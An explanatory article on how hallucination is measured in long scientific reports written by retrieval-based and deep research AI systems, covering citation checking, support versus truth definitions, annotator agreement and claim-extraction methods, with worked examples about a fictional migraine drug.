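# Measuring hallucination in long scientific reports written from retrieved sources

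## What is a source-grounded scientific report, and how is it checked?

A source-grounded report is a long text that a language model writes from documents it has retrieved, usually with citations to them. A scientist might ask for a review of a drug's trials, or a summary of what biologists know about a gene, and get several pages with references within minutes. A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. It can write a plausible review article without any sources, but some of the statements will then have no basis, which researchers call hallucination. References are especially prone to it. A team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, fabricated 78–90% of its research citations, according to the University of Washington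 (2026).

Giving the model real documents to write from reduces hallucination. It also makes hallucination measurable, because anyone can compare a claim in the report with the text it supposedly came from. A claim here means a statement that evidence could support or refute.

### Retrieval-augmented generation

The basic technique is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches a collection of documents, selects the passages relevant to the question, and has a model write from them. A passage is a short part of a document, often about a paragraph long.

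Antony, Gökdemir and colleagues (2026), in *VILLA*, explain the procedure for a virology project in which a model had to list mutations in influenza proteins. They cut 239 papers into 10,327 passages. A program known as an embedder turned each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, in such a way that texts on similar subjects receive similar vectors. When a question arrives, the embedder converts it too, and a retriever computes the distance between the question's vector **p** and each passage's vector **c**:

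d(**p**, **c**) = 1 − (**p** · **c**) / (‖**p**‖ ‖**c**‖)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so the distance is zero when they point the same way and grows as the angle widens. The retriever keeps the few closest passages within a set distance and adds their text to the prompt. The prompt also instructs the model to look for the answer only in that text, but nothing in the procedure prevents it from using what it learned in training.

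### Deep research systems

Plain retrieval-augmented generation searches once, using the user's exact question. This works poorly when the question is broad or the right search terms only become clear after some reading. A deep research system is a model, or a group of models, that plans its searches, reads sources and writes a cited report, searching again as needed. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity sell such systems, and *SurveyWeave* (2026) lists their products alongside research prototypes such as STORM.

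*Deep Research* (Shi, Chen et al., 2025) divides such a system into four components. Query planning breaks the question into smaller ones, either all at once or in sequence, with the result of one search shaping the next. Information acquisition runs the searches and filters the results. Memory management stores interim findings and revises or discards them as the work goes on. Answer generation turns the remaining findings into a report with citations. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) describes much the same loop and observes that systems with quite different ambitions increasingly converge on it.

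The loop produces many citations. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) counted the web addresses in answers from ten systems, most of which are now more than a year old. Google's deep research system gave 113 per question and OpenAI's gave 41, while models that ran a single search gave between 3 and 24. Few readers will open a hundred links, which is one reason researchers have turned to automated checking.

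### OpenScholar and PaperQA2

Two systems built for the scientific literature recur in research on this subject. OpenScholar comes from the University of Washington and Ai2, whose paper on it appeared in *Nature* in February 2026. It draws on 45 million open-access papers, and Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026) describes an index of snippets from their full text, so that retrieval can reach past the abstract. Patel, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *DeepScholar-Bench*, who ran OpenScholar as one of several systems under test, set out its four stages:

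1. It retrieves passages by similarity, reranks them and writes a first draft with citations.
2. It generates up to three comments on the draft, such as a missing topic, and issues new searches if a comment calls for more evidence.
3. It rewrites the draft until it has dealt with the comments.
4. It checks that statements in need of a citation have one, and inserts citations where they are missing.

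The fourth stage adds citations without removing content, so a sentence that no source bears out could survive it.

Sixteen scientists compared OpenScholar's answers with answers by human experts and preferred OpenScholar's 51% of the time. The figure was 70% with GPT-4o as the writer inside the same pipeline and 32% with GPT-4o alone. These are preferences between whole answers, and a scientist can prefer an answer that contains an unsupported sentence. According to Nature Asia (2026), the researchers who published the work in *Nature* emphasise that systems of this kind cannot fully automate the synthesis of scientific literature.

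PaperQA2, from the non-profit research organisation FutureHouse, is closer to a deep research system in that the model chooses its own next step. Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024), in *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge*, gave it four tools. The first turns the request into a keyword search and splits the papers it finds into passages. The second ranks the passages, then has a language model summarise each of the best ones in light of the question and score its relevance. The third finds more papers by following citations to and from the relevant ones. The fourth writes the answer from the top-ranked summaries. On a set of difficult biology questions, PaperQA2 used about 14 papers per question, and its accuracy fell when Skarlinski and colleagues forced it to use the tools in a fixed order. Writing from summaries matters for checking because an error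 in a summary can pass into the answer even if the original passage was clear.

PaperQA2 could use only the text of papers, but its successor, PaperQA3, also reads figures and tables. *Introducing PaperQA3* (White, Braza and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of why that helps. In the paper on AlphaFold2, a program that predicts protein structures, a figure shows that removing one much-discussed component had only a modest effect on accuracy, but the text does not mention this result.

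### Why retrieval does not end hallucination

Suppose a system has retrieved passages from two trials of a fictional migraine drug, Q. Trial A followed adults, whose headache days fell from eight a month to six. Trial B followed adolescents and counted only missed school days, which fell by a third. A report written from these passages could still be wrong in several ways.

- The model misreads a passage: "Q cut headache days by six a month [A]." They fell *to* six, which is a cut of two.
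- It merges two papers: "Q reduces headache days in adults and adolescents [A, B]." Nobody counted headache days in the adolescents.
- It adds something remembered from training: "Q is unsafe in pregnancy [A]." Neither trial mentions pregnancy, though the warning may well be true.
- It attaches the wrong citation: "Q reduced missed school days among adolescents [A]." That finding belongs to trial B.

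Real reports contain errors like these. Skarlinski and colleagues used PaperQA2 to write 240 encyclopaedia articles about human genes. Experts graded a sample of statements from these articles and the matching Wikipedia articles, without knowing where each statement came from. They found that 13.5% of the PaperQA2 statements had a citation that did not support them, compared with 24.9% of the Wikipedia statements. The researchers then examined the 23 PaperQA2 failures by hand. Twelve were reasoning problems, in which the statement contradicted its sources, stretched them too far or had no basis in any of them, and they considered one trivial. The other ten were attribution problems, in which another source in the article probably supported the statement or the citation was too broad to be useful, so nearly half of the "unsupported" statements may have been true.

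In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) worry more about merging than about any other failure in a literature survey. A confidently worded sentence can merge several papers into a claim that none of them makes. Common scores for machine-written surveys, such as overlap with a human-made bibliography, do not detect this.

Some wrong citations probably start with the retrieval method. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) point out in their position paper *From Fluent to Verifiable* that the distance between vectors reflects shared subject matter and carries little information about what a study found. A search on "treatment X reduces symptom Y" will bring up papers that mention X and Y, including one that found no effect. The model then cites that paper because the retrieved passage appears to support the sentence it is writing.

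A report can cite a source that does not exist even when the system writing it searches the live web. Rao and colleagues found that 3–13% of the cited web addresses, depending on the system, were dead and had no record in the Wayback Machine, a large archive of old web pages. They count these as invented, although the archive misses some real pages. The two deep research systems had a combined rate of 10.7%, against 4.8% for the single-search models. Google's system accounts for this gap, with a rate of 13.3%, while OpenAI's rate of 3.5% was below the single-search average, so the gap is not good evidence that repeated search leads to more invented addresses.

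Experts who know the material well find further kinds of error. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to judge a retrieval-based system's answers about papers the scientists had written, and derived 20 error patterns from 68 questions and answers. One expert judged an answer about tests of a microphone array to be accurate but incomplete because it left out the main test.

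### From a report to a rate

To measure hallucination in a report, researchers extract its claims, choose the evidence pool, match the claims to evidence, reach a verdict on each claim, and aggregate the verdicts into a rate. Every step involves a choice, so two teams can get different rates from the same report.

Extracting claims first requires deciding how much text to check at a time. A sentence is the easiest unit, but "Q reduced headache days in adults and missed school days in adolescents" contains two findings, and one may be correct while the other is wrong. Smaller units separate the findings but require more checks, and splitting a sentence may distort its meaning. Evaluators also have to choose whether to check all claims, a random sample, or only those with a citation. The procedure can examine only what is in the report, so the missing microphone test would not count against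 it, and a claim too vague to check may not either.

The evidence pool is the text a claim is checked against. It can be the cited passage, everything the system retrieved, the full papers or the wider literature. Suppose the report on drug Q contains ten claims, the four faulty ones above and six sound ones. Four fail when checked against the cited passages. Three fail when checked against everything retrieved, because that pool includes trial B, which supports the school-days claim. The wider literature might also support the pregnancy warning, which would leave two. The unsupported rate for the same report could therefore be 40%, 30% or 20%, depending on the pool.

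Practical limits often narrow this choice. *RefVerifier* (2026), which presents a tool for checking the references in manuscripts, sought open-access copies of 992 cited works and could not download 421. More than half of those had no free copy anywhere. A text-only pool also leaves out evidence in figures, such as the AlphaFold2 result.

Matching means finding the part of the pool that bears on the claim. This is easy in an abstract but much harder in a full paper. In two small tests of about 65 claims each, RefVerifier found the right evidence for 98% of claims when it searched abstracts and 68% when it searched full papers. Matching also involves deciding which citation goes with which claim, because writers often put one reference at the end of several sentences. Patel and colleagues allow for this by accepting support from sources cited within a set number of sentences of the claim.

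To reach a verdict, a person or a program compares the claim with the evidence. The program, called a checker, is now usually another large language model. Patel and colleagues give theirs a claim and the text of its references and have it return 1 if the references support the claim and 0 if they do not. Other teams use labels that also distinguish evidence against a claim from a lack of evidence. The verdict also depends on the question the checker is given. Ding and colleagues distinguish whether a claim is true from whether the cited source supports it, and the pregnancy warning could pass one test and fail the other. Checkers also make mistakes, so any rate calculated from their verdicts is an estimate.

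One program can do several of these jobs. In ScholarQA-CS2, a set of computer science questions for testing deep research systems, a language model lists the claims in each section of a report with their citations and judges whether the citations fully support each claim. The model relies on excerpts that the system under test has supplied from its sources. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) explains that a claim can earn half credit when only its source's title is available, so some of the score may rest on text that the model never saw.

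The last step is to calculate the unsupported rate, which is the number of unsupported claims divided by the number of claims checked. The rate depends on which claims are counted. In the gene articles, 83.0% of all graded statements had a supporting citation, or 86.1% if statements with no citation are excluded. The rate also depends on how reports are combined. If one report has 5 unsupported claims out of 10 and another has 9 out of 90, pooling the claims gives a rate of 14%, while averaging the two reports' rates gives 30%.

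## What counts as an unsupported claim?

Researchers use the word "hallucination" for several different faults. The definition in *Attribution Techniques for Mitigating Hallucinated Information in RAG Systems* (2026), a survey of methods for tying generated text to its sources, covers text that is factually wrong, text that lacks support, and text that does not fit the question or the references. An unsupported rate means little until its authors say which fault they counted. Four questions need separate answers:

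- Does the cited work exist?
- Does the cited work support the claim?
- Does anything that the system retrieved support the claim?
- Is the claim true?

The sentence "Q is unsafe in pregnancy [A]", from the report on the fictional migraine drug, would pass if an evaluator checked only whether references exist, because trial A exists. It would fail a check for support, because neither trial mentions pregnancy. To check whether it is true, an evaluator would have to search the medical literature.

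Some researchers check only whether the retrieved material contains a claim. *Framework for Grounding Healthcare LLMs in a Causal Knowledge Graph* (2026) describes a pilot system for heart medicine in which the model answers from a retrieved set of causal statements, each with a subject, a relation and an object. A claim is unsupported if its subject-relation-object pattern is missing from that set, even if the claim is well established in cardiology.

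### Does the cited work exist?

Whether a cited work exists is the easiest question to answer on a large scale. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers for citations to works that do not exist. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which host manuscripts that have not been peer reviewed, and from PubMed Central, an archive of journal articles. The researchers searched for each cited title in two large bibliographic databases and found 95.1% of them. They then used a language model to discard entries that were not academic works and to repair badly extracted titles, and looked up the remainder in Google Scholar.

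Some real references fail any such search because they contain a formatting error or come from an obscure journal. Zhao and colleagues therefore measured the share of unmatched references before language models came into wide use and counted only the excess over that baseline as fabricated, without labelling individual references. By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, which specialises in social science and law. If the trend held to the end of the year, the four collections gained 146,932 fabricated references in 2025.

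The percentages come from papers that people chose to submit, so they are not rates for machine-written reports. Zhao and colleagues consider them a lower bound. Their check may also weaken over time. They accept a title as real if several papers in Google Scholar cite it, so an invented title would pass if enough authors copied it. They found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that match no real publication and exist only as citations in other papers.

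For web links, existence is harder to define, because a real page can disappear. Rao and colleagues classify a dead link as stale if it has an archived copy and as invented if it doesn't. In their comparison of ten systems, between 5% and 18% of each system's links were dead. Counting stale links along with invented ones can reverse the ranking of two systems. OpenAI's deep research system had a higher share of dead links than GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that ran a single search (10.1% against 5.4%). But about two-thirds of the deep research system's dead links had an archived copy and none of GPT-4.1's did, so GPT-4.1 had the higher share of invented links (5.4% against 3.5%), although its figure rests on only 336 links. In a second test, with 168,021 links from three models, the share of dead links also varied by subject, from 5.4% for business questions to 11.4% for theology.

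A reference may be real but not support the sentence it follows. Zhao and colleagues consider this problem more common than fabricated references and harder to detect.

### The support standard

The usual standard for support goes back to Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, who worked at Google and called their framework Attributable to Identified Sources. It rests on a simple test. Take a sentence *s* and the source text *P* that the system offers for it, and ask whether one could accurately say "According to *P*, *s*". The full definition has four conditions:

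1. The system provides *P*, which is one or more parts of some larger body of text.
2. A reader can tell what the sentence means in its context.
3. The sentence, restated so that it makes sense on its own, is a statement and not, for example, a question.
4. A generic hearer would, with a chosen level of confidence, affirm "According to *P*" followed by the restated sentence.

The restatement matters because a sentence's meaning can depend on the sentences around it. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks about George Harrison's first solo album and the system answers, "He was 25 years old." The claim to check is that George Harrison was 25 when "Wonderwall Music" came out. The source gives his date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the album's release date, November 1968, but not his age. The claim is still supported because a hearer can calculate his age from those dates. A claim therefore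 counts as supported if it follows from the source, even if the source doesn't state it.

The standard is otherwise strict. Rashkin and colleagues told annotators to accept a text only if the source supported all of it, and to reject it for misleading wording, missing context or a slightly altered detail. Before seeing the source, annotators also had to decide whether they understood the text, because people forgive vague writing when they can use the source to fill the gaps.

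By design, the framework does not test whether a sentence is true. A sentence that accurately repeats an error in the source *P* passes, and Rashkin and colleagues suggest measuring source quality separately.

Rashkin and colleagues tested the framework on conversational answers, news summaries and descriptions of tables, and annotators could set aside any source that required expert knowledge to understand. Many sources in a scientific report would require it. The generic hearer then has to be a specialist, and a specialist reading a trial report fills in much that the text does not state. Rashkin and colleagues asked annotators to assume nothing beyond the text, but they acknowledge that an annotator's background and expertise will affect some verdicts.

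### Three labels

The "according to" test gives the same answer for a claim that the source refutes and a claim that the source never mentions. Fact-checking datasets often separate the two. SciFact, a widely used set of scientific claims paired with abstracts, has labels for support, refutation and no information. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, a project on checking deep research reports, use "supported", "contradictory" and "inconclusive". If *E* is the evidence pool, *c* is the claim, and *E* ⊨ *c* means that the evidence is enough to establish the claim, the scheme is:

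- **Supported:** *E* ⊨ *c*
- **Contradicted:** *E* ⊨ not-*c*
- **Not enough information:** neither holds

"Q cut headache days by six a month" is contradicted, because trial A reports a fall from eight to six, which is a fall of two. There is not enough information to judge the pregnancy warning. A larger evidence pool could well support the warning, but is unlikely to support the six-day figure.

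Many final scores do not distinguish claims that contradict the sources from claims that the sources neither support nor contradict. Huang and colleagues, for example, merge "contradictory" and "inconclusive" into "unsupported" before they score a checker. This makes different methods easier to compare, but a reader of the merged score cannot tell whether a system misreads its sources or adds things they do not contain.

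### Disputed cases

Many sentences do not fit neatly under any label, often because they contain several findings and only some have support. Huang and colleagues label the whole sentence by its worst part. It is contradictory if the evidence refutes any part, and otherwise inconclusive if any part lacks support. They judge whole sentences because splitting them automatically introduces errors. Long sentences are less likely to pass under this rule. If each part had a 90% chance of being supported, independently of the others, only about 73% of three-part sentences would pass. Earlier work was more lenient with Factcheck-Bench, a set of claims from chatbot answers, and counted claims labelled "partially supported" as true. Huang and colleagues did the same when they tested their checker on that set.

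Background knowledge is another difficulty. A report on drug Q might open with "Migraine is a common disorder" and give no source. Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2026) have a class for such statements in *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation*. They gave AI agents a short overview of a published computer science paper, with its figures, tables and references, and asked them to write the full paper. They did this for 51 papers, and a language model compared the claims in each result with the original. A claim is "neutral" if the original does not contain it but it is a reasonable general statement or an additional detail that conflicts with nothing. This avoids penalising textbook knowledge, but a plausible detail that the agent made up is also neutral if the original paper does not address it. Under the three-label scheme, with the same paper as evidence, both kinds of claim would be labelled "not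 enough information" and count as unsupported.

Opinions are usually not counted as unsupported claims. The checker's instructions in *HalluPeer* (2026), a benchmark of errors in peer reviews, exempt subjective judgements such as how novel a paper is, so a review containing only opinions would be counted as having no hallucinations.

Inferences across several papers are harder to judge, but drawing them is much of the reason for writing a review. Rashkin and colleagues allow a sentence to draw on several passages and to require some reasoning. In their example, the running times of three films (178, 179 and 201 minutes) are added to get 558 minutes for the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy. Even this sum depends on knowing which films make up the trilogy and that all three figures are for the cinema versions. Huang and colleagues require an inference to be transparent and logically valid, without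 speculation. Scientific comparisons often break that rule even when every number is correct. For example, if headache days fell by a quarter in trial A and missed school days fell by a third in trial B, which tested treatment Q, it does not follow that Q works better in adolescents, because the trials measured different things.

An overclaim goes further than its evidence, for instance by dropping a "may" or by extending a result to people who weren't studied. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues, 2026) defines overclaiming as exaggerating a claim's scope, exclusivity or certainty, and gives the example "Cognitive behavioural therapy eliminates all symptoms of depression."

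Human annotators can miss overclaims. SciFact labels the claim "CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer" as supported. The cited abstract reports no convincing link between *common* variants of the CHEK2 gene and breast cancer in post-menopausal women. It also reports that a rare mutation was more frequent among patients, with an odds ratio of 2.26, although the confidence interval (0.99 to 5.15) just includes 1, which would mean no effect. The claim extends the finding about common variants to the whole gene. When Huang and colleagues had the label re-examined, the claim was judged false.

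How an overclaim affects the score depends on the scoring scheme. An overclaim fails Rashkin and colleagues' standard. Miyai and colleagues class overly strong generalisations as minor contradictions, and their headline figure of 3 to 12 hallucinations per paper, depending on the agent, counts only major ones. Abu Ahmad and colleagues observe that overclaims are often too sweeping to be worth checking. A program that selects checkable claims would skip those.

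The table applies three of these schemes to the four faulty sentences in the report on drug Q. It assumes that the two trials replace the original paper in Miyai and colleagues' comparison, and that other studies confirm the pregnancy warning but do not cover headache days in adolescents.

| Sentence | Rashkin and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | Miyai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Q cut headache days by six a month [A]." | Not attributable | Contradictory | Major contradiction |
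| "Q reduces headache days in adults and adolescents [A, B]." | Not attributable | Inconclusive | Minor contradiction or neutral |
| "Q is unsafe in pregnancy [A]." | Not attributable | Supported | Neutral |
| "Q reduced missed school days among adolescents [A]." | Not attributable | Supported | Supported |
| **Sentences that count against the report** | **4** | **2** | **1** |

### SciFactCheck: three types of error

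The choice between definitions would matter less if these faults usually occurred together, since a system that did badly on one would do badly on the others. SciFactCheck, a benchmark by Abu Ahmad and colleagues, offers some evidence on whether they do. Its 2,500 prompts each cover one scientific concept, with 500 prompts in each of five domains: engineering, life sciences, physical sciences and mathematics, social and behavioural sciences, and arts and humanities. Most concepts come from survey papers with more than 100 citations, and those for arts and humanities come from an online encyclopaedia of philosophy. Each model wrote a paragraph of about 200 words on the concept and then, in answer to a second prompt, listed references to support it.

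The researchers tested 18 models, most of them in pairs to compare a general model with a version of it trained further on scientific text. Only two, OpenScholar and Perplexity's Sonar, use retrieval. The other 16 answered from memory, so the error rates are weak evidence about source-grounded reports. The relationships between the measures are of more interest here.

Abu Ahmad and colleagues measured three types of error:

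- **Unverifiability** means that trustworthy sources do not support a claim. Two programs split each paragraph into small claims and checked them. OpenFActScore compared them with the survey paper or encyclopaedia article behind the prompt, and VeriScore compared them with Google search results.
- **Overclaim** had no ready-made measure, so the researchers used two indirect ones. One program rated how certain the wording sounded on a scale from 1 to 6. The other measure was the average log probability that the model gave to its own words, which indicates the model's internal confidence.
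- **Attribution** errors are fabricated references. The researchers looked up each title or identifier in Crossref, a registry of publications, and combined the share of real references with a requirement to give enough of them.

Across 15,000 responses from six models, most of the correlations between these measures were close to zero. Even the two measures of unverifiability correlated at only 0.22. A model that lists real publications may still write paragraphs that are hard to verify. Sonar had the best reference score (0.451) but the lowest scores on both measures of unverifiability. GPT-4o-mini had the best VeriScore result (0.728) and a reference score of only 0.257.

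Abu Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the three types are largely independent, but the weak correlations could also come from noisy measurement, since OpenFActScore's verdicts hardly agreed with human ones. The overclaim measures have a more basic problem, because neither compares the text with any evidence. "Q reduces headache days" is a fair summary if the trial found a clear effect and an overclaim if it found only a possible one, but it sounds equally certain either way. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has established whether these measures capture overclaiming. Their finding that the scientifically trained models used more certain language is therefore weak evidence of overclaiming, especially since the median scores were so close (4.87 and 4.84).

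### Which claims need checking?

Abu Ahmad and colleagues also ran a pilot study in which human annotators judged 958 claims from paragraphs written by GPT-4o-mini and Sonar. Each domain had two annotators with at least a bachelor's degree in the relevant field. They first decided whether a claim was scientifically worth checking and then, if it was, whether the reference material supported it.

The annotators agreed on 77% of claims about whether to check them at all. Much of that would have happened by chance, because most claims received the same answer. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

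κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For whether a claim needed checking, κ was 0.29, which implies that chance would have produced agreement on about 68% of claims. For whether the evidence supported the claim, κ was 0.30 overall, but it was 0.57 in the life sciences and 0.06 in arts and humanities.

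Vague wording caused many of the disputes. Annotators disagreed about "Silver nanoparticles provide superior antibacterial coatings for medical implants", which does not say what the coatings are superior to. They also disagreed about a claim that climate-induced migration can create fertile ground for conflict. One annotator took "conflict" to mean any social tension, and the other considered the claim too vague to verify. Disagreements like these affect the denominator of the unsupported rate. If one team marks vague claims unsupported and another leaves them out, the second team will report a lower rate for the same text.

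Agreement between the programs and the annotators was no better, with a κ of 0.27 for VeriScore and 0.05 for OpenFActScore. VeriScore had an advantage because the annotators worked mainly from the search results it had retrieved. Checking whether references exist was much easier, and the automatic check matched a manual one on 90% of 115 references. But of the 35 references that existed, only 25 were relevant to the concept in the prompt.

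### Support or truth?

The main dispute over definitions is whether a claim should count as hallucinated when its source does not support it or when it is false. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, write the two definitions formally. Let *R* be the reference text. An answer is hallucinated

- under the support definition, if it contains any claim *c* for which *R* ⊨ *c* does not hold;
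- under the truth definition, if it contains any claim *c* for which *R* ⊨ not-*c*, or any specific claim that is false.

The definitions give different labels when an answer adds something true that the reference does not mention. Valjakka and colleagues had people label 900 short answers to general-knowledge questions for truth, then had language models label the same answers under each definition. The people judged 499 answers to be free of hallucination. Of these, GPT-5.4 flagged 381 when instructed to check for support and 76 when instructed to check for truth. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 84 and 54, so the models evidently applied the same instructions differently. The reference answers were very short, so an answer could easily add something true that they lacked. The effect is probably smaller when the evidence is a full paper.

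The support definition is useful because other people can repeat the check. The claim and the source are both fixed, so a second evaluator can read the same passage and see why the first one objected. The check also tests whether a reader who follows a citation will find the evidence there. Valjakka and colleagues criticise the use of this definition for general-knowledge questions, but accept that it is often the right one when a model writes from supplied sources.

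Huang and colleagues argue that claims should be judged by whether they are true. They point out that a cited source may be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked, so a report can follow its sources closely and still mislead its reader. Checking citations also misses claims that have none, which often combine findings from several papers. Someone who asks for a report on drug Q wants to know what the drug does, and the wording of trial A matters only insofar as it helps answer that.

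Checking whether a claim is true takes much more work than checking whether a source supports it. According to Huang and colleagues, a single difficult claim can take hours to check and a report may contain hundreds, and specialists working alone judged only 60.8% of a set of test claims correctly. The evidence may also be poor. When VeriScore searched the web to check arts and humanities claims for SciFactCheck, it drew on Facebook more often than any other site.

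Whether a claim counts as supported can also change as research continues. One SciFact claim, which the study behind it supports, states that medication for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) does not increase the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults. Huang and colleagues' checker rejected the claim because newer studies, with longer follow-up, report a modest rise in cardiovascular disease. But those studies cover a broader range of conditions, including high blood pressure, so it is debatable whether they refute a claim about serious events. An evaluator who checks the claim only against the cited study does not have to settle that question.

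For reports written from retrieved sources, support is probably the better main measure, because evaluators can apply it consistently and it tests the citations that readers rely on. It doesn't measure whether the sources are reliable, so a report that accurately restated a badly flawed review article would have no unsupported claims.

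## How is a report broken into claims and matched to its citations?

To check whether sources support a report, evaluators first split the report into claims and match each claim to a source. An extractor, a language model instructed to rewrite text as separate claims, usually does the splitting. If it merges, repeats or omits claims, it changes which claims are counted in the unsupported rate.

### Extracting claims from one sentence

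Suppose that trial A, the trial of drug Q in adults, also tested an older drug, R. Among all patients on Q, headache days fell by 25%. Among patients who took their tablets every day, they fell by 40% with Q and 30% with R. A report describes the trial like this:

"Trial A compared Q with R in adults with migraine. Q cut headache days by 40% in patients who took it daily, more than R did [A]."

The second sentence is accurate, and it contains a number, a comparison and a condition. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, describe an extractor called Claimify, which takes one sentence at a time and can also see the sentences around it. It would handle this one in three stages:

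1. It decides whether the sentence contains anything verifiable and removes the rest. "Encouragingly" would go. A sentence such as "These results are exciting" would go entirely.
2. It looks for ambiguity. "It" could mean the trial or either drug, but the context points to Q. If the context does not settle the meaning, Claimify discards the whole sentence, including any part that was clear.
3. It splits the sentence into claims that make sense on their own, with inferred context in square brackets:
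   - "Q cut headache days by 40% in [adults with migraine] who took it daily."
   - "Headache days fell more with Q than with R in [adults with migraine] who took the drugs daily."

The condition has to appear in both claims. The brackets show the checker which words the extractor inferred, since those are less reliable than the rest.

Some other extractors split the sentence first and restore the context afterwards, and some do everything in a single prompt. *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) compared several arrangements using 635 sentences that people had split by hand. Splitting one sentence at a time gave better results than splitting a whole response at once. Results got worse when the model skipped restoring context or did it without writing it out. The best arrangement had an F1 score of 81.8 out of 100. F1 combines the share of extracted claims that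 match the human ones with the share of human claims that the extractor found.

Choosing which claims to check is partly a matter of judgement. Abu Ahmad and colleagues found that people often disagree about which scientific claims need checking. Splitting sentences into separate claims has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a claim that California and New York banned plastic bags. An extractor could split it by state, then into "California has implemented a ban" and "California exists". Trivial claims like these nearly always pass the check, so they lower the unsupported rate without improving the report.

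### Lost conditions and multiplied errors

A careless extractor might split the sentence about Q into these three claims:

- "Q cut headache days by 40%."
- "Patients took Q daily."
- "Headache days fell more with Q than with R."

The original sentence was accurate, but the trial supports none of the three claims it was split into. The trial contradicts the first, because the fall among all patients was 25%. It also contradicts the second if some patients missed doses. The third may be true, but the trial gives no overall figure for R.

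In practice, extractors can state a condition as fact or drop it. *MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2025), a project on checking medical answers, applied the instructions from an older method, FActScore, to a sentence about what a doctor may recommend *if* a patient's tests are rare or uncommon. The output included "The tests are rare" and "The tests are uncommon", which state the condition as fact. It also included the recommendation without its condition.

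Not every missing detail matters, so Metropolitansky and Larson propose judging an extractor by its effect on the verdict. Let *c* be the extracted claim and *c*⁺ the same claim with all the available context restored. An evaluator retrieves evidence for each separately, *E* for *c* and *E*⁺ for *c*⁺. The lost context did harm if exactly one of these holds:

*E* ⊨ *c*  or  *E*⁺ ⊨ *c*⁺

"Q cut headache days by 40%" fails this test because the evidence supports only the version with the condition. The test can miss cases where both versions pass, but on different evidence. For example, the claim that "Miller" is an architect might pass because a building designer has that name, even though the original sentence called a different Miller the architect of a policy.

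Splitting a text into claims can also count one error several times. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026), in *TriQua*, use a text that places France in Europe and puts its population at 64.5 million as of 2026, excluding overseas departments. RefChecker, an extractor that writes each claim as a subject, a relation and an object, produces four claims, three of which contain the population figure. VeriScore, one of the programs in the SciFactCheck study, produces two, because it keeps the population sentence whole. TriQua also produces four units, but it separates the population from its two qualifiers (the year and the exclusion), so the figure appears only once. If the population figure were the only error, a strict checker would reject three of RefChecker's four claims, one of VeriScore's two and one of TriQua's four, giving unsupported rates of 75%, 50% and 25% for the same text.

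An extractor can also hide an error by correcting it. *DecMetrics* (2025) considers a response that gives the wrong birth date for the actor Lanny Flaherty. If the extractor writes the correct date in the claim, the claim passes and the response gets credit for a fact it got wrong.

### Small units or whole sentences?

FActScore (2023) made small units the standard. It splits a machine-written biography into "atomic facts", short sentences with one piece of information each, and compares them with Wikipedia. SAFE (2024) adds instructions to FActScore's splitting prompt, uses a second prompt to restore each fact's context, and searches Google for evidence. Biographies suit this approach because many of their sentences state a simple fact about one person.

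Text on other subjects is harder to split into claims than biographies are. Liu and colleagues had a language model judge whether extracted claims followed from the original text. 99.5% of RefChecker's claims did for biographies, compared with 92.9% for longer answers on subjects such as business, psychology and virology. VeriScore, which keeps qualifiers attached to the claim, dropped less, from 99.6% to 97.0%.

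A good extractor seldom changes a claim's meaning. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two authors compared 410 extracted claims with the 15 responses they came from, and found one factual error and 13 claims that a reader could not interpret without the surrounding text. But a small error rate per claim matters more when a whole sentence fails if any one of its claims fails.

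Judging whole sentences avoids such errors and also makes Huang and colleagues' DeepFact test set compatible with any future checker, whatever units it uses. Their own checker uses the full report to interpret each sentence, so it does not need an extractor to restore the context. It judged 83.4% of test sentences correctly, compared with 55.9% for SAFE and 52.5% for VeriScore, when all three used the same language model. SAFE accepted only 41% of the supported sentences, and VeriScore only 37%.

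That gap is weak evidence about splitting, because the DeepFact checker also searches more deeply than SAFE. It retrieves whole documents and queries them with follow-up questions, while SAFE relies on search snippets. GPT-Researcher, a general research agent that the team adapted to the task, reached 69.1%, which suggests that much of the advantage comes from the search.

Liu and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison on short claims that came with their evidence. The same model checked each claim either whole or split into parts, and a split claim failed if any part failed. Checking whole claims gave an F1 score of 86.2, while the three splitting methods scored between 81.1 and 85.9. With a second model the gap was wider (87.6 against 81.5 to 83.5), mainly because splitting led the checker to reject more supported claims. Because the evidence was supplied, the test could not show whether narrower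 claims make better search queries, which is one possible benefit of splitting.

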